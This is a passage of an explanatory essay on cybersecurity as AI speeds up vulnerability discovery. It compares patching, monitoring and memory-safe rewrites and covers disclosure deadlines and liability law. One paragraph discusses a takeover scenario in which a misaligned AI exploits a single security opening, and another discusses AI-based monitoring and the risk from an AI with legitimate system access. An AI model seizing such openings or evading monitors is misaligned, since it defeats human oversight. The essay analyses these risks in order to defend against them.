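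Attackers are getting faster, though the published measures look contradictory. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter'*, cites VulnCheck's finding that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first six months of 2026. Kutscher gives Mandiant's estimate of the average as minus seven days, which means that attackers often struck before a patch existed. The average can be negative even when the median is long, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months pull it down. The two firms also see different cases. An organisation that patches in nine days is early enough for the typical exploited flaw, but even immediate patching cannot protect the first victims of a zero-day.

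Sources also disagree about how much the workload has grown. Epoch AI found that the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published in June was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the Mythos announcement. But Lichtenberg cites a separate count in which the number of flaws that need urgent patching had hardly increased. If that count is right, the job is manageable only for defenders who can pick out the dangerous flaws instead of trying to patch everything.

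Hurrying a change also carries risk. Over six days in November 2026, Microsoft 365 failed for nearly 24 hours, US aviation authorities grounded every flight in the country for over four hours, and several banks and a classified government network had problems. None of the companies or agencies involved has called its failure an attack, and most of the failures happened while people were changing or repairing something. Microsoft traced its failure to a bug in an update from July, and the aviation failure involved a contractor replacing cables. These cases show why operators of important systems want to test a change before installing it, but they aren't evidence that security patches in particular are dangerous. A complete rewrite is a much bigger change than a patch, so operators would want to test it for longer.

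### Monitoring and the base-rate problem

Monitoring can start sooner than patching or redesign. It needs no source code or cooperation from the software's maker, and it can cover systems that nobody will patch or rewrite. It can also catch an attacker who logs in with a stolen password, which memory-safe code does not prevent. An organisation that already collects records of logins and network traffic may be able to add useful alarms within days.

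Making those alarms reliable is harder, because nearly everything a large network does is harmless. Suppose a company records a billion events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. Its detector catches 90% of malicious events and raises a false alarm for only one harmless event in a million. Each day it produces 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is

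9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

This is the base-rate problem. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, even from a very accurate detector. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, the company needs about 21 analysts working eight-hour days. To make half the alarms real, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about nine in a billion.

Tuning the detector to the company's normal activity reduces false alarms but risks missing attacks. A second check can help more. Suppose an AI system investigates every alarm and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. About 8 true and 10 false alarms would then reach people, so nearly half would be real. This works only if the AI system doesn't make the same mistakes as the detector.

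Defenders also have to respond before the attacker has finished. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, attackers spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. The median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. People can't respond that quickly, so a defender would have to let software disconnect machines or lock accounts automatically. With 1,000 false alarms a day, these automatic responses would cause a lot of disruption.

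Routers and remote-access equipment are hard to monitor because they often can't run the usual security software, and Kutscher reports that espionage groups target them for this reason. One family of malware stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90. These devices are also good candidates for redesign because they process data from anyone on the internet.

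We don't know how well monitoring would work against the best AI attackers. Quinn reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview a significant improvement over earlier models, but could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

### Which should come first?

Bradley and Sastry's programme and DARPA's TRACTOR are both based on the view that patching individual flaws can't keep up. Project Glasswing has strengthened their case, since AI found tens of thousands of candidate flaws within months and maintainers fixed a few hundred. Each fix left the code in the language that had allowed the mistake. Translating the code into a memory-safe language takes more work, but afterwards nobody has to find, report and fix each memory error the translation removed, or install the patch.

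Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also thinks the final state of cybersecurity strongly favours the defender. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) is his reply to a scenario in which a misaligned AI eventually takes over the world. He argues that the scenario gives the AI enormous technical progress while the rest of the world barely improves its defences, and that progress as fast as the scenario assumes could get us to that final state. This is plausible for code that owners can replace quickly, but a misaligned AI might need only one good opportunity before then. Carlini and colleagues likewise expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, after a transition that may be "tumultuous".

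In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further than memory safety and propose that powerful AI should run only on hardware and software proven to meet human requirements. AI would find the proofs, and simple programs would check them. Their central argument is that even a superintelligent attacker can't do what is mathematically impossible.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), replies that a proof is about a model of the world, and that nobody has models of people, organisms or complex machines accurate enough to support strong guarantees. To guarantee anything about a physical device, someone would also have to keep inspecting the device to confirm that nobody had altered it. Dickson doubts that AI will help with these problems soon enough.

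Dickson's objection is convincing against a proof that an AI will do no harm in the world, but much weaker against a proof that an image decoder never writes outside its memory, because the second proof only needs a model of a processor. Even that model is not trivial to get right, as the 35 discrepancies in the xv6 hardware tests showed. The doubt about timing now looks too pessimistic for software, given how many proofs AI wrote in 2026.

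The argument for patching first is that attackers exploit the software people run today. A patch may change only a few lines, so it is easier to test than a rewrite, and an automatic update can deliver it within days. If an attacker with Mythos-level abilities appears next month, a translation that arrives next year will be too late. Rewritten programs will also need patches, because they still have logic errors and unsafe code. Mozilla made 271 fixes in one release, which shows what patching can achieve with enough staff. But most maintainers don't have enough staff, and finding more flaws for them doesn't help them fix any.

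In support of monitoring, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024) that AI could do security work that has always been too laborious for people, such as reviewing suspicious actions one by one and granting each employee only the permissions a task needs. In the example above, AI would do the work of the 21 analysts. This could start before any program is rewritten, and it would also help against an AI that already has legitimate access to a company's systems, a threat that safe code does little to stop. But defenders would have to trust the AI that does the reviewing, and a memory-safe language requires less trust of this kind.

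### One year and five years

A rough calculation shows how the answer depends on the period. Suppose attackers learn of ten exploitable flaws a year in a C program, and each leaves a machine open for 20 days before its patch arrives. That is 200 flaw-days a year. Suppose also that:

- faster patching starts after three months and halves the delay
- monitoring starts after one month and stops half of all attacks in time, which counts here as halving the flaw-days
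- a rewrite arrives after nine months and removes 70% of the flaws

| Measure | Flaw-days in the first year | Flaw-days over five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1,000 |
| Faster patching | 125 | 525 |
| Monitoring | 108 | 508 |
| Rewrite | 165 | 405 |
| All three | 62 | 122 |

In the first year, the rewrite helps least because it spends most of the year unfinished. It overtakes faster patching after two years and monitoring after about two years and five months. If the rewrite arrives after *T* years, its five-year total is

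200*T* + 60(5 − *T*) = 300 + 140*T*.

This stays below the 525 for faster patching only if *T* is less than about 1.6 years. A three-year project would do worse than faster patching over this period, although it would eventually catch up. On a machine that gets new software only every 20 years, the rewrite might not be installed within the period.

These numbers are invented, and some of the simplifications favour patching. If AI doubled the number of flaws attackers learn of, every total in the table would double and the ranking would stay the same. But the Qualys data suggest that patches also arrive later when there are more of them, which would worsen the result for patching most. The table leaves out stolen passwords and misconfiguration, where monitoring has a clear advantage. It also leaves out the staff each measure needs, and in a small company the same few people would have to handle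 all three.

Combining the measures works much better than using any one alone, because each reduces risk that the others leave. Monitoring and patching cover the months before the rewrite is ready. The rewrite then leaves fewer patches to install and fewer attacks to detect. For an organisation that can't afford everything at once, it seems sensible to begin with alarms and urgent patches while starting to rewrite the few exposed components that need the most patches, since a rewrite postponed until patching is under control might never begin.

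### Deadlines, insurance and liability

Governments can change how quickly software owners act. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued a directive for US civilian federal agencies, partly because of attackers' use of AI. Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reports that agencies have three days to fix a system affected by the most serious flaws, disable it or take it off the internet. According to CyberScoop, the deadline depends on how many of four criteria a flaw meets. If it meets all four, the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in.

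Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting these deadlines. CISA was already setting short deadlines before then. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one from Tuesday 27 October for flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use. CISA (2026) requires this speed for urgent flaws but lets agencies postpone work on less dangerous ones.

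Three days is very short, given that organisations in general leave 35% of instances open after four weeks. The directive doesn't bind private companies, but Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, expects that insurers may use it as a benchmark. A company that patches slowly might then pay more for cover or have trouble with a claim.

The people who report flaws are also shortening their deadlines. The software industry has usually given maintainers 90 days before a flaw is published. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets targets of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others and 7 for those that attackers are already exploiting. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for more time. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will generally wait another 30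 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. If organisations are as slow with these patches as they were with the flaws in the Qualys data, about a third of machines would still be unpatched when Anthropic publishes the details.

All of these deadlines reward fast patching. They encourage redesign only indirectly, by making each flaw more burdensome for the people responsible. In the example above, a rewrite would reduce a team's emergencies from ten a year to three, which might be enough to persuade a manager. The option to disable or disconnect a system encourages redesign more directly, because it reduces the attack surface at once and may show that nobody needed the system.

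Guidance on redesign has been weaker. CISA and the FBI asked makers of important software in memory-unsafe languages to publish a plan for memory safety by the start of 2026, but compliance was voluntary. A plan is also easy to publish and commits a company to very little. Government buyers could go further by requiring memory-safe code in new products that process untrusted data, starting with routers and remote-access equipment.

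Liability would give software vendors more financial reason to replace C code that still works, because their customers now usually bear the losses from a break-in. The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer may have to compensate consumers for injury, damaged property or lost data if its product was defective, including when the manufacturer failed to supply a necessary security update. Open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product can still be liable. Vendors therefore have a reason to pay for maintaining the volunteer-run libraries they depend on or translating them into memory-safe code.

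The directive covers consumers' losses but not businesses', so its effect on industrial and corporate software may be small. It also won't speed up work on equipment already in use. If the maker of an old controller has gone out of business, nobody is left to sue or write a patch, and the owner can only isolate, monitor or replace the controller.
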